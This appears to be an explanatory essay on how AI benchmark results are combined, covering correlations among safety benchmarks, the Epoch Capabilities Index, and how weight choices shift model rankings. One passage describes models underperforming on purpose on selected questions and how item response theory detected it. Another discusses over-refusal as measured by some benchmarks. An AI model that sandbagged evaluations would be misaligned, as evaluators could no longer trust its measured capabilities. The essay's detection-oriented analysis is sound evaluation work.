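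The groups only partly match the benchmarks' labels. Five of the eight benchmarks are labeled as tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, but only three of them fall mainly in the refusal-strictness group. Do-Not-Answer fits better with a test of truthfulness, and AdvBench with a test of health questions. A team that averaged all eight would give five-eighths of the weight to benchmarks labeled "refusal", even though no five of the benchmarks measure the same ability.

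Some safety benchmarks are also negatively correlated. Models that do well on HarmBench, which rewards refusing harmful requests, tend to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful (correlation around −0.7). If scores on the two had equal variance, the variance of their average would be less than a third of what it would be if they were uncorrelated. Averaging would hide most of the difference between a model that refuses nearly everything and one that refuses almost nothing.

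Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared how 53 models ranked on 56 benchmarks. They grouped benchmarks said to measure the same concept and tested whether the rankings within each group agreed more with one another than with those from the other benchmarks.

Benchmarks for the same safety concept often correlated only weakly. Among capability benchmarks, those for reasoning and those for knowledge often correlated as strongly across the two labels as within them. In some cases, correlations depended more on the format of the questions than on their subject. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

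Moving weight from knowledge tests to reasoning tests may barely alter a ranking, since both order the models in much the same way, but moving it from one bias benchmark to another could alter the ranking a lot, even though the published weight for "bias" stays the same. A weak correlation between two bias benchmarks does not show that either is bad, because, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge, they may define bias in different but equally legitimate ways.

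Neither study answers the question for biology, cyber offence and autonomy. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied how models behave, but a model's refusal to explain how to make a weapon doesn't show whether it could. A team could run the same analysis on dangerous-capability results from enough models, but many of those results are confidential, and far fewer than 134 models have taken the expensive tests.

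### Letting data set the influence of each benchmark

Statistical methods can also replace weights that people choose. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many public benchmarks into one number for each model. Epoch does not decide what percentage each benchmark gets. It fits a curve much like the one in item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of questions:

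expected score on a benchmark = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. Fitting finds the values of all three that best reproduce the published scores. Models do not all have to take the same tests, as long as enough of them have taken more than one to connect the results.

A benchmark's influence then depends on how much its scores change with a model's capability. The expected score rises fastest when a model gets about half the questions right, at a rate of a × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25a, where a is the benchmark's steepness. For a model that scores 95%, the rate is a × 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05a. If two benchmarks are equally steep, the one where the model scores 50% is therefore about five times as sensitive to its capability as the one where it scores 95%. Once the best models answer nearly all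 of a benchmark's questions correctly, it loses most of its influence over their overall scores, even if no one removes it.

This solves a problem with fixed weights, under which a test still counts long after it has stopped distinguishing between models. It also corrects for benchmark difficulty. In a simple average, a model that wasn't tested on the hardest benchmarks would look better than one that was.

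Epoch still chooses the benchmarks and assumes that one number can summarise a model. A similar index built from ten mathematics benchmarks and one biology benchmark would mostly reflect what the mathematics benchmarks had in common. If a model did far better in biology than its mathematics scores predicted, the procedure would treat most of the difference as error, even though a tester looking for dangerous models would want to investigate that difference first.

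Item response theory is useful even without a single overall score. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten well-chosen questions could predict a model's full score on several safety benchmarks, which cut the cost of testing by 97% to 99%. A team could spend the savings on domains with weaker tests. The method can also detect models that fail easy questions but pass hard ones, which may mean they are underperforming on purpose. When the researchers instructed models to behave differently on selected questions, the method detected at least 80% of the cases, but it also flagged 10% of the models that were behaving normally.

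### Why weights matter for some models and hardly at all for others

A weighted mean changes in a simple way when someone moves weight between two domains:

change in score = weight moved × (score in the domain that gains − score in the domain that loses).

If 10 percentage points of weight move from speed to mathematics, GPT-5's AGI score rises by 0.10 × (100 − 30), or 7 points. A model that scored 57% in all ten domains would have the same original score, but reweighting the domains would not change it.

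Reweighting is less likely to change a ranking when domain scores are highly correlated across models. Suppose every model in a group scores about 20 points lower in biology than in cyber. Moving 10 percentage points of weight from cyber to biology lowers all of their scores by about 2 points and leaves their order unchanged. A model that scores 30 points higher in biology than in cyber would instead rise by 3 points. It would gain about 5 points on the others and may overtake several of them.

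An analyst who compares two weightings should therefore report how similar the rankings are and also list the models whose ranks changed most, with their domain scores. A large change in rank gives a safety team a reason to look at the model, whichever weighting is better.

Domain scores can also stop being correlated, for example if only some developers filter dangerous biology out of their training data. The choice of weights could then determine the ranking, even if it made no difference the year before.

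Statistical results can't show which harm matters more, because the calculations contain no information about harm. Suppose two tests, one on growing a pathogen and one on defacing websites, rank 100 models in the same order. Any split of the weight between them would produce the same ranking, so the ranking gives no reason to prefer one split over another. A government would still want a much stricter threshold for the pathogen test.

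Even deciding which end of a scale is better may require a value judgement. The analysis of safety benchmarks found that models differ in how strictly they refuse, but it did not establish how strict they should be. A hospital that needs answers about poisons could reasonably prefer a more permissive model than a school that wants to keep students away from them.

Data-driven weights have a particular weakness when used for early warning. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed questions on which every model got the same result, because those questions don't distinguish between models. That is the right choice for comparing models, but in a dangerous-capability suite, a task that every model fails may be the one that would signal a serious new threat. A purely statistical method would give that task no weight until some model had passed it.
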